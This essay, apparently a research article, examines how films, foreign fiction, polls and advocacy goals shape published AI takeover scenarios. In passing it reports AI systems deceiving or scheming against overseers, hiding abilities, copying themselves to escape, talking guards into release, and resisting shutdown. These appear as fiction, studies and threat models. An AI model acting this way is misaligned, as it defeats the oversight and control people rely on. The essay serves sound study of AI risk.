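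Yet most of the students thought the films exaggerated, and they put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that what people can picture differs from what they expect, and they call the shortage of detailed good futures an "imagination gap". If authors have the same gap, they could think a slow loss of control is more likely than a sudden one and still write about the sudden one, because its plot already exists.

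The study can't show that films cause the gap. Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask about other subjects, such as medicine or housing, and people may find disasters of any kind easier to describe than happy societies. If so, dystopian films would be another result of that tendency. The sample was also small, young and urban. The students interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied less on films and more on their own experience. Researchers who write takeover scenarios have much more experience with AI than these students, so films ought to influence them less.

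Vicsek and Pinter want stories with more utopian ambition, while the 25 academics whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed for their 2022 article on missing AI narratives wanted more mundane ones. The interviewees, from fields including literature, computing and the social sciences, thought that the dominant stories present AI either as a menace or as a cure for everything. The film they mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001*. They wanted stories about AI in factories, farms, supply chains and post offices. One said storytellers seldom spend time in such places, and another predicted that many stories about AI would be "boring stories".

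A structural takeover would probably begin in such places, so this gap is relevant even though the scholars mostly wanted to hear about everyday benefits and injustices. Chubb and her colleagues collected opinions about stories and didn't count the stories themselves. In the interviews, which took place in the summer of 2020, some participants dismissed human-level AI as a matter for science fiction. AI's progress since then has made that judgment hard to defend, which suggests that an expert's sense of which stories are realistic can go out of date too.

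### Generalizing from fictional evidence

In 2007, Yudkowsky gave the main argument against reasoning from films. Part of it is that a storyteller can't write "I don't know", but the larger problem is that films influence which possibilities people consider in the first place.

Yudkowsky's essay explains this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one future among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and the first 98 are needed just to narrow the field to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that narrowing. Even if the answer is a firm "no", the conversation stays on armies and who will win instead of turning to questions such as how many kinds of mind an AI could have.

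When Yudkowsky suggested building a very smart AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical precedent. He didn't think that viewers believed the films were real, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films.

Yudkowsky caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion of devices that link brains to computers, somebody mentioned a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a man who didn't exist. This is only an anecdote, but it is direct evidence that novels influence the reasoning of people who write about AI risk, including one who was on guard against it.

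Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of using other authors' imaginations was that people stop using their own. If so, fiction could make scenarios cluster even if nobody copied a scene, because writers would never get as far as the other possibilities. He offered little evidence for this beyond his own observations and the psychology of the time, and some priming experiments from that period later failed to replicate.

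The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because it has appeared in a story. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He got the details wrong, and his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about such a weapon in 1939, he could have dismissed it as science fiction. They were right that it was possible, even though the novel had influenced Szilard, who read it the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

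The blog post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* recommends extra skepticism toward a prediction that could be the plot of a successful film, would make for interesting times and is due within three or four decades. Its main example is *Contagion* (2011), a film about a virus that kills at least a quarter of the people it infects, some of them within 48 hours. The 2020 pandemic was much slower and less deadly. But a prediction in 2011 that a pandemic would soon disrupt the whole world would have met all three conditions and been right. The film got the kind of event right even though it got the details wrong, so a test based on resemblance to fiction needs to judge the two separately.

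### "It's not like the Terminator"

AI safety writers have spent years trying to distance their work from *The Terminator*. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large risks, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's AI risk work "had a Terminator in it". Amnon Eden, who co-edited a collection of essays on superintelligence, reported in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that serious writers reject the robot uprising almost without exception and worry about an AI that is indifferent to people rather than one that hates them.

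A pseudonymous writer called skluug checked this against the films and found that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* series, doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. HAL kills to protect its mission. These are the motives that safety writers usually give a misaligned AI. skluug concluded that advocates disown the comparison mainly because they fear sounding silly. The columnist Matthew Yglesias had put the comparison to the journalist Kelsey Piper and got a very negative reaction. He agreed with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*.

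The remaining differences between the scenarios and *The Terminator* are mostly in the action. Nobody expects time travel, and Skynet never does anything especially clever. skluug suspects that the film gives humans a chance because there would be no film otherwise, in which case the real danger would be worse than the one in *The Terminator*.

But Skynet is also a single, general, agentic AI. In the second film, it learns so fast that it becomes self-aware 25 days after its launch. On the features that Clarke and Martin used to compare scenarios, it is very close to Sable and Clymer's U3. When authors say their scenario is nothing like *The Terminator*, they are usually rejecting the robots and the malice, which aren't among those features. Their scenario can still have the same speed and number of AIs. As skluug acknowledges, the comparison works much less well for part 1 of Christiano's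 *What failure looks like*, which has no AI like Skynet.

skluug explains the resemblance without borrowing. People write stories about AI turning on humanity, the argument goes, because AI might really do it. A novelist and a researcher could each start from the thought that a machine might become more powerful than people and not share their goals, and end up with similar plots. That would support the plausibility explanation, though only for the general idea. It wouldn't explain why so many of the best-known stories also have one AI and a sudden jump.

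### From the laboratory to the screen

Influence has also run from researchers to film-makers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing, published an argument that many later scenarios rely on. If a machine could outdo any person at every intellectual task, including designing machines, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Virginia Tech Special Collections quotes, he concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

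Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001*, according to The Guardian's obituary, but the film doesn't support treating HAL as Good's idea. HAL never improves itself or builds a successor, and there is no intelligence explosion. Good mostly saw computers as a marvelous tool and only occasionally suspected that they might become dangerous, according to The Independent. The consultation shows that a researcher and a film-maker were in contact, but not who thought of the rebellion. There is better evidence that the film took a smaller detail from research. Marvin Minsky, the film's main adviser on AI, remembered in *I created part of "2001"* that the mechanical hands on screen were exactly like real ones.

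The exchange began before Kubrick's film. Right after the passage about the last invention, Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

The captive AI that talks its way out also has a mixed history. In 2002, twelve years before *Ex Machina*, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations and persuaded both of his human guards to let it out. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film, consulted the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. When a scenario published after 2014 includes a manipulative captive, the idea may therefore have come from the film, from earlier discussions among researchers, or from thinking about what a clever prisoner would do, and even the scenario's author may not know which.

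The Future of Life Institute now commissions the stories it wants to see. It has run a contest in which teams imagine worlds with friendly AI and has helped sponsor another for television scripts about fair uses of AI. According to Scientific American, the winning script of the first television contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and the plot begins with a murder.

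## Do other cultures imagine AI takeover differently?

Most people who write takeover scenarios read and write in English and have seen many of the same films. If their scenarios are alike because such futures are likely, authors who grew up with other stories should imagine much the same takeovers, but if the plot is mostly inherited, they should imagine different ones.

Comparing countries can help show whether plausibility or tradition explains the clustering only if the countries' traditions are separate. Suppose the chance of finding similar stories in two isolated countries is 80% if plausibility explains the clustering and 40% if tradition does. Finding them would then double the odds in favor of plausibility. But if people in both countries have seen *The Terminator*, similar stories are likely under either explanation, and finding them would barely change the odds.

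Different cultures could also tell similar stories because storytellers everywhere have the same needs. Japanese audiences may want a villain and a decisive ending as much as American audiences do. So comparing cultures can show whether one tradition is responsible for the clustering, but not whether the stories recur because they are plausible or because they meet the needs of storytelling.

### Japan after *Astro Boy*

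Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, is the usual evidence that Japanese people imagine robots as friends, but it also shows conflict between robots and humans. Its hero is a robot boy who protects humans. His inventor builds him to replace a dead son and sells him to a circus when he fails to grow, and people in the series often treat robots cruelly. In a storyline from the mid-1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight founds a country for robots, and Astro Boy sides with him. Tezuka had already drawn an artificial human leading a robot revolt in *Metropolis* (1949).

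His *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68) is darker still. In 3404, the last humans live in five underground cities and obey the computers that run them. Two of the computers quarrel over a fugitive and start a nuclear war that destroys all five cities. None of Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios, written about fifty years later, is driven by a war between AIs.

Other Japanese authors leave out the battle. In Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), computers that provide services over the telephone learn people's secrets and use them to keep order. The survivors in Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis* (2006) believe that robots conquered the world in a war, but an android persuades one of them that the war never happened. In Mado Nozaki's *Titan* (2020), AI does nearly all the work, and a psychologist has to counsel an AI that is no longer coping. Michielsen's *Post-Work Worlds* interprets the novel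 as an exploration of what happens to work, value and hidden human labor. The novel has the elements of a structural takeover, but its plot doesn't set people against machines.

These examples don't show how common such plots are, since anyone who searches a large literature for neglected takeover stories will find some. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) took a more systematic approach in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They worked with six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors to choose 115 fictional AIs, including 55 from Japan and 52 from the United States. Two experts rated the AIs on several features, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. A cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, produced four types.

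| Type | Number of AIs | Average friendliness | Average connection to networks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | 0.07 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | 0.02 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | 0.98 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | 0.11 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The infrastructure type most resembles Sable and U3, because its AIs are networked and good at many things. On average, these AIs are almost as friendly as the humanlike ones, even though they include Skynet. In this collection, then, networked AIs with general abilities aren't usually hostile.

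Osawa and colleagues pooled the countries and did not test for differences between Japanese and American works, but their figures put a rough limit on how large one difference could be. They rated how much each AI acts as part of a group, and the average over all 115 is about 0.11. Even if every AI that acts in a group came from one country, that country's average would be at most about 0.24. So AIs that act alone dominate both the Japanese and the American entries.

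The selection rules weaken this evidence. The experts took only one AI from each work, and when several AIs were alike, they kept only the original. The resulting collection shows variety well but doesn't show how often writers reuse a character.

### Chinese films, stories and safety research

*The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its 2023 sequel are among China's most successful science fiction films. Both feature MOSS, a computer that watches people through a red lens much like HAL's. During the sequel's credits, viewers learn that MOSS caused several of the disasters in the plot and has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity. Liu Cixin's original novella has no secretive, general AI. The film-makers added one, and its lens suggests they took the idea from HAL.

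*Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) examines two Chinese short stories about AI, neither of which is a takeover story. Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" alternates between a depressed woman's life with robots and Alan Turing's conversations with a machine. Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" is a fable about a robot storyteller. Two stories can't represent a country's literature, however.

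Liu's early novel *China 2185*, which circulated online, comes closer. A digital copy of a dead man multiplies inside the country's computer network and founds a republic there. The republic threatens the government until the government cuts off the electricity. English-language scenarios seldom develop this reversal. The rebels, however, are copies of a person rather than machines with goals of their own.

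Chinese researchers who work on AI safety describe dangers that readers of *AI 2027* would recognize. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with several other Chinese researchers and many Western ones. They warned that AIs could gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy themselves across the world's servers, all of which also happen in the heist and escape plots. The risks listed in a Chinese standards committee's governance framework from the same year include AI that replicates itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people.

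In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American model had copied itself in 50% of trials and a Chinese model in 90%. The team warned that such systems could form an "AI species" and collude against humans. This takeover scenario involves a population of AIs, but they are still agents that turn against people.

The proposed remedies differ more than the feared dangers. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, a worry that Yudkowsky and Soares would share. But Zeng and his colleagues want people and AIs to adapt their values to each other and build a common society, whereas MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop the technology.

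This agreement about the dangers is weak evidence for plausibility, because the Chinese and Western researchers are in close contact. Yao's co-authors on the *Science* article included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known Western researchers who warn about AI risk, and the Fudan team tested for a danger that Western laboratories had already listed. Still, the Chinese researchers are experts who could have rejected the scenario, and they took it seriously.

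Official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their political and economic conclusions differ, according to research cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). These strategies are plans for national development, so they are poor evidence of how each country imagines AI takeover.

### India and the Soviet Union

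In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (*Robot*, 2010), a scientist gives emotions to his android, Chitti. Chitti falls in love with the scientist's fiancée, and a rival scientist installs a chip that makes it violent. Chitti builds an army of copies of itself before its maker removes the chip, and a court orders it dismantled. In the sequel, *2.0* (2018), Chitti returns as the hero. The army of machines is familiar from Hollywood, but a human causes the revolt, people recover control, and the robot redeems itself.

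Soviet fiction is a better test of independence, because Soviet writers saw far fewer American films. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer releases metal crabs that can do little except gather metal and build more crabs. He hopes that competition among them will breed a better weapon, but a large crab eventually kills him for the metal in his teeth. The crabs have no secret plan and no general intelligence. One of the neglected takeovers by narrow AI might start this way, although the disaster in the story never leaves the island.

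Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of 25 chapters arranged by region, covers many more traditions. One chapter contrasts the evil robot and the funny robot in Soviet science fiction, and others discuss the stories of the Bengali author Satyajit Ray, recent Chilean fiction and Indigenous ideas about AI. Because the contributors interpret works from their regions rather than counting plots, the collection can show that alternatives to Hollywood's AI exist, but not how often people in each region write about a takeover.

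Cave and Dihal's earlier work shows how a catalog of stories can limit a comparison between cultures. They identified eight common stories about AI in 300 works, chiefly in English. In one of these, the "uprising", AI escapes control and sets about destroying humanity. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, adapted four of the eight for a survey of about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States, which YouGov ran in December 2022 and January 2023. They reworded the uprising as a story about "a malevolent super-intelligence that is more powerful than humans and overthrows its creators".

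Most respondents in all four countries knew the four stories. People most often said they had been influenced by the idea of AI as a source of military power, and the uprising story came second everywhere except Japan. In Japan, 34% said none of the stories had influenced their thinking, compared with 9% in India.

Since the stories came from an English-language catalog, these answers show how far English-language plots have spread. An open question about what the stories left out was a better way to find local alternatives. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, which Bode and colleagues say echo the uprising story. Few Japanese respondents named particular works, which surprised the researchers. Respondents in several countries, above all the United States, worried about people using AI for bad purposes,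 which the uprising story leaves out.

The Indian respondents answered in English, so they may have seen more Hollywood films than most Indians. Knowing an uprising story doesn't make people oppose the technology. Bode and colleagues note that India was the only country in a 2020 Ipsos poll where a majority, 56%, supported autonomous weapons.

### Optimism about AI and fear of losing control

Most international polls ask about AI in general, so they are a poor guide to beliefs about takeover. People can expect AI to improve healthcare and still fear that it will take over.

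Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, in addition to an American sample, for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of adults in both the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Generation Z (people now in their teens and twenties) in both the United States and India called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with only 13% in China and Italy and 12% in Japan and Thailand. On this measure, the gap between the United States and Italy is as large as the gap between the United States and China. Italians look worried in Pew's poll and relaxed in GlobeScan's, partly because the age groups differ and partly because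 someone can be mildly concerned without thinking the danger very serious.

Attitudes can also change much faster than a storytelling tradition. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of Germans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Neither country developed a new storytelling tradition in that time, so news, politics or experience with AI products are more likely causes.

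Fewer polls include direct questions about losing control. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* combines questions from different organizations. Across 12 questions about superintelligence and loss of control, asked in 10 countries, about 62% of answers expressed concern on average. The figure was 49% for questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, also from 10 countries, and 28% for a smaller group of questions from two countries about the perceived risk of extinction. People may worry about an outcome they consider unlikely, so "Are you concerned?" and "Will it happen?" can produce very different results in the same country.

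The numbers are lower still when people rank possible causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% of respondents in each of nine countries put AI or robots among the three most likely causes. Opinion also varied within the West, with people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative about AI than people in the other five countries, all European.

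A 2026 poll by the research firm Public First reached more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that loss of human control was among the most common fears and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". They give no national figures for that fear. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson connect this optimism with hopes for economic growth, which would explain the pattern without reference to stories.

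### Does the West fear robots while Japan loves them?

The low level of alarm among young Japanese people is weak evidence for the common claim that Japan loves robots, because young Italians are about equally calm and nobody attributes their calm to a love of robots. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* also finds that Japanese respondents are pessimistic about AI in several ways, much like people in some Western countries.

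The Japanese answers may not express love or fear of AI. In the surveys that Stanford HAI analyzed, people in Japan were consistently among the least likely to agree with statements about AI, including those about nervousness and those about excitement. Japanese respondents also chose "unsure" unusually often in the four-country survey about AI in war. Bode and colleagues mention research showing that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in polls, which would make both enthusiasm and fear look weaker than they are.

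Some of the difference between Japan and the West is real. In *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno (2022) explain that the Japanese words for intelligence and mind refer symbolically to the heart as much as the brain. When AI research reached Japan in the 1960s, engineers therefore associated intelligence with emotion and with having a body, and AI often went together with humanoid robots. This could help explain why so many Japanese stories are about a robot's feelings and its place in society. A program that spreads invisibly through data centers fits less naturally into such stories.

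But the idea that Japan loves its robots is also a form of publicity. White and Katsuno observe that Japanese roboticists have promoted it as often as foreign scholars have. Šabanović (2014) studied projects including PARO, a robot seal, and found that researchers appealed to Japanese culture partly to win acceptance for their work. In an interview with the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson on CaMP Anthropology, White said that official visions of families living intimately with robots strike some people in Japan, too, as somewhat creepy.

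The claim is no better as a description of fiction. Tezuka drew robot revolts and a nuclear war between computers, and American film-makers invented R2-D2 and WALL-E. *Terminator 2* (1991) has a robot protector as a hero.

### Shared films and selective translation

The traditions have influenced one another for a century. A Tokyo theater staged *R.U.R.* in 1924. Tezuka said a still from Fritz Lang's German film *Metropolis* had inspired his comic of the same name, although he had not seen the film. The directors of *The Matrix* showed their producer the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) to explain what they wanted to make. But Hollywood has the greatest reach. Osawa and colleagues say that American science fiction strongly influences every country, including Japan, and Vicsek and Pinter found that their Hungarian interviewees mostly cited Western films.

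The revolt of a created being nevertheless appears in works as far apart as *R.U.R.*, Tezuka's comics and *Enthiran*, so American films can't be its only source. The plot in which one secretive, general AI plans the end of humanity is harder to find outside the English-speaking world. The clearest example from elsewhere is MOSS, whose makers evidently knew HAL. This suggests that people in many places fear losing control of what they create, while the details of the best-known scenarios owe more to a particular tradition. But this conclusion rests on a few hand-picked works, and a survey of untranslated fiction could overturn it.

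Translation affects which works foreigners can compare. Both stories in Nummi's thesis appear in *Broken Stars* (2019), an English-language anthology selected and translated by the American author Ken Liu. If Liu had preferred stories about rebellious computers, English-speaking readers might have a different impression of Chinese AI fiction. Publishers and officials also filter what reaches translators. *China 2185*, which includes a digital copy of Mao Zedong and a rebellion against the state, never had a regular Chinese publisher. If few stories about machine uprisings are published in a country, that may reflect what authors can publish rather than what they imagine.

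## How do advocacy goals decide which takeover mechanisms get publicized?

Publishers and officials can keep a takeover story from readers, but authors who want to change policy also choose to leave some out. A campaigner with 45 minutes in a politician's office has time to describe one or two ways that AI might take over. The choice depends partly on what the campaigner thinks likely, and partly on what the politician will believe, remember and be able to act on.

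At least five requirements limit which takeover *mechanisms* get publicized. A mechanism is the means by which an AI gains power, such as an escape or a pandemic.

| A public scenario should be | Mechanisms this favors | Mechanisms this drops |
|---|---|---|
| Believable to outsiders | Gradual growth, careful companies, familiar weapons | Sudden leaps, exotic technology, absurd coincidences |
| Short | One AI on one route | Rival AIs, setbacks, wars and market crashes along the way |
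| Close to current AI | Chatbots and agents that deceive their overseers | New kinds of AI, takeovers decades away |
| Safe to publish | Invented companies, vaguely described weapons | Plots that need a real culprit or a working recipe |
| A lead-in to the author's remedy | Dangers that a law or treaty could stop | Dangers with nobody to regulate |

The right-hand column isn't a list of unlikely events. Authors have called several of the things they left out entirely plausible.

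### What outsiders will believe

Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable's developer, Galvanic, more careful than they expect the worst real companies to be. Galvanic has other AIs watch Sable and sets traps for it. The story therefore leaves out a simpler route, in which a company just tells its AI to improve itself as much as it can. Yet on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most reckless company matters most, because if three companies hold back and a fourth rushes ahead, the fourth builds superintelligence.

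Even real events can be too strange for a story. Another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggests that readers wouldn't have believed in a company that released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while its most advanced chatbot was calling itself Hitler. xAI did all of this with Grok in 2025.

Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated the danger with a stranger weapon than Sable's pandemic. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines that scenario, in which an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and kills everyone with microscopic machines that multiply like bacteria. People had long argued about whether this was a good example. In *For FAI*, an older forum discussion, one commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so at least one would probably work. If so, an author can replace the nanobots with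 a disease without weakening the argument, but readers will then hear a lot about disease and very little about the other technologies.

The AI Futures Project suspects AI will be good at manipulating people, but it tried not to make the plot of *AI 2027* depend on this because its overall forecast would be the same without it. It gave this explanation after the statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova debated on their podcast whether an AI could really manipulate people. Not relying on manipulation makes the scenario harder to attack, but it also gives manipulation a smaller part than the team's own expectations might justify.

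Campaigners face the same problem in person. Leticia García Martínez briefs British lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that bringing up an AI escaping its developers can seem abrupt. So she starts with a 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and shows lawmakers the list of signatories.

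Campaigners can also be too cautious about what people will accept. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and members of parliament, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, over 100 lawmakers had signed it, as García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement mentions extinction and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it doesn't describe any takeover mechanism, so a lawmaker could sign it without believing in a particular one.

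### Short, and close to current AI

AI in Context had 40 minutes of video to tell Sable's story and explain the book's arguments. It lists eight changes to the story and says two were for simplicity, one was to make Sable more like current AI, and five were for both reasons.

In the book, Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours and has more than a trillion thoughts, each a list of 16,384 numbers. If each thought were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. Sable also influences its own training by repeating the thoughts it wants future versions to have. In AI in Context's video, it adjusts its internal settings directly, which takes less time to explain. Partly for the same reason, AI in Context also cut the scene in which Sable hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

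The two reasons can affect a plot in opposite ways. To simplify the story, AI in Context removed the smaller versions of Sable, including one that specializes in biology. To make Sable more like current systems, it replaced one enormous mind with many separate copies. A preference for familiar technology therefore doesn't always favor the single powerful AI of the standard story. It should also count against a sudden jump in ability, since the public has mostly seen AI improve one model at a time.

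Yudkowsky and Soares set their story in the near future, but on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website they describe three openings they didn't use. In one, AI spreads slowly through the economy. In another, researchers find a way for AI to keep learning throughout its life or to learn from much less data. In the third, progress stalls, people decide that AI was a bubble, and somebody finds a much better method about a decade later. The third would make an awkward campaign story, because the skeptics seem to be right for most of it.

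A single storyline also leaves out events that are individually unlikely. AI Futures Project gives three examples of shocks that could delay AI: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer who follows the most likely course of events will leave out all three. But if the shocks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The team says this is one reason its median date for powerful AI was later than the date it considered most likely.

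*AI 2027* also had to hold readers' attention. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." According to the column, the team spent nearly a year on its predictions before Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. If the predictions did come first, the need to be engaging affected the style more than the choice of mechanism. The columnist still worried that dramatic storytelling could miss duller outcomes, such as AI that is generally well behaved.

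The team kept one plot step in the slowdown ending despite a known weakness. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, a brilliant AI, neither notices that people have caught it nor fights back. Kokotajlo answered that he had considered this objection earlier but left the story alone because it could make sense in several ways. For example, Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. His explanations are reasonable, but a longer scenario could have included one of them.

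Lawmakers need a short explanation because they will have to repeat it. García Martínez recommends phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". She also recommends using experiments on real systems to persuade people who are unimpressed by chatbots, such as a staffer who told her ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She often uses a 2024 study by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their instructions, because a video explains it in under two minutes. This favors stories about deceptive AI over stories about an economy that gradually stops needing people, which no laboratory can demonstrate in two minutes.

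### What is safe to print

The leading company in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, is a composite of real American laboratories because the team decided not to single one out. Using an invented company avoids an argument over whether a real one would behave so badly. It also makes it harder to write about dangers that depend on a particular company's habits, such as how it checks its models or who can overrule its chief executive.

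Weapons are a more serious problem. The Sable story, *AI 2027* and Clymer's story all feature engineered diseases, but no responsible author would explain how to make one. The safest mechanisms to publish are those that readers will accept without technical detail. A takeover through an obscure flaw in power grid software might be just as likely, but it would be hard to make convincing without describing the flaw.

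This filter is hard to detect from the text alone. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus complains that each new AI appears with no explanation of how anyone built it. The same gap would appear whether the writers were hiding a dangerous method or didn't know one. For *AI 2027*, ignorance is much more likely, since nobody in 2025 knew how to build Agent-4.

### Mechanisms that fit a remedy

One lawmaker interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier. ControlAI can offer lawmakers a clear next step, a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour politician Alex Sobel introduced it in the British parliament. Private members' bills like this one rarely become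 law.

A ban suits a story in which somebody builds a machine that nobody can control better than it suits gradual disempowerment, where there is no single product to forbid and each decision to use AI may be harmless by itself. A campaigner who described gradual disempowerment would have more trouble answering the lawmaker's question.

The remedy an advocate favors doesn't always determine the takeover mechanism, though. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable to support drastic limits. According to *More Was Possible*, they argue that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The video tells nearly the same story, but its companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, directs viewers to reading, training and jobs in AI safety.

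Mechanisms and remedies would also match if writers were just recommending what follows from their beliefs. Collier, in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, contrasts Sable's story with *AI 2027*, where humanity fails for "plausible, conditional, human reasons" and could have succeeded. Someone who thinks people could still make better decisions will recommend better decisions, while someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence will want to stop anyone from building it. There would be more reason to suspect that advocacy goals drove the choice of mechanism if a group changed its remedy and then, without new evidence, adopted a new mechanism to match.

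### Companies, investors, critics and governments

AI safety campaigners are a small part of the competition for attention. ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025. According to its own impact report (ControlAI, 2026), it worked with video creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. García Martínez cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

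*AI companies.* Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Mechanize's founders consider the most plausible future risks to be those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or finding loopholes in a task. They also argue that companies make AI safer by releasing it, observing the problems and fixing them. The remedy filter applies here too, since the risks they emphasize are ones a company can fix while it continues to build. They may well believe their argument, just as ControlAI may believe in its ban.

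The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives, so in his story the disaster comes from caution. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the manifesto to illustrate the politics of investors who benefit from promises too distant and vague to check, and argues that such investors present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty. The paper is theoretical, so it shows that these investors have a motive but doesn't measure how much the stories increase investment.

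In his criticism of *AI 2027*, Marcus wrote that it doesn't describe any other scenarios, but he acknowledged in a footnote that it has two and said he was focusing on the darker one. Critics also have limited space, and the more extreme ending is easier to criticize.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, warned the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. On the same trip, he announced that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and focus on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security. A security ministry can respond more easily to autonomous agents and hostile users than to people's gradual loss of economic influence, which would result partly from the growth that governments want.

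### Three criticisms of scenarios as advocacy

Mechanize's founders argue that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories in place of testable claims. They found that the book's chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and almost no experimental research. The book's online supplement lists real incidents, including AI systems that cheated or blackmailed people in tests, but the founders consider this behavior human rather than alien. They also argue that, without specific evidence, it is implausible that friendly AIs are hiding their motives, just as it is implausible that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned.

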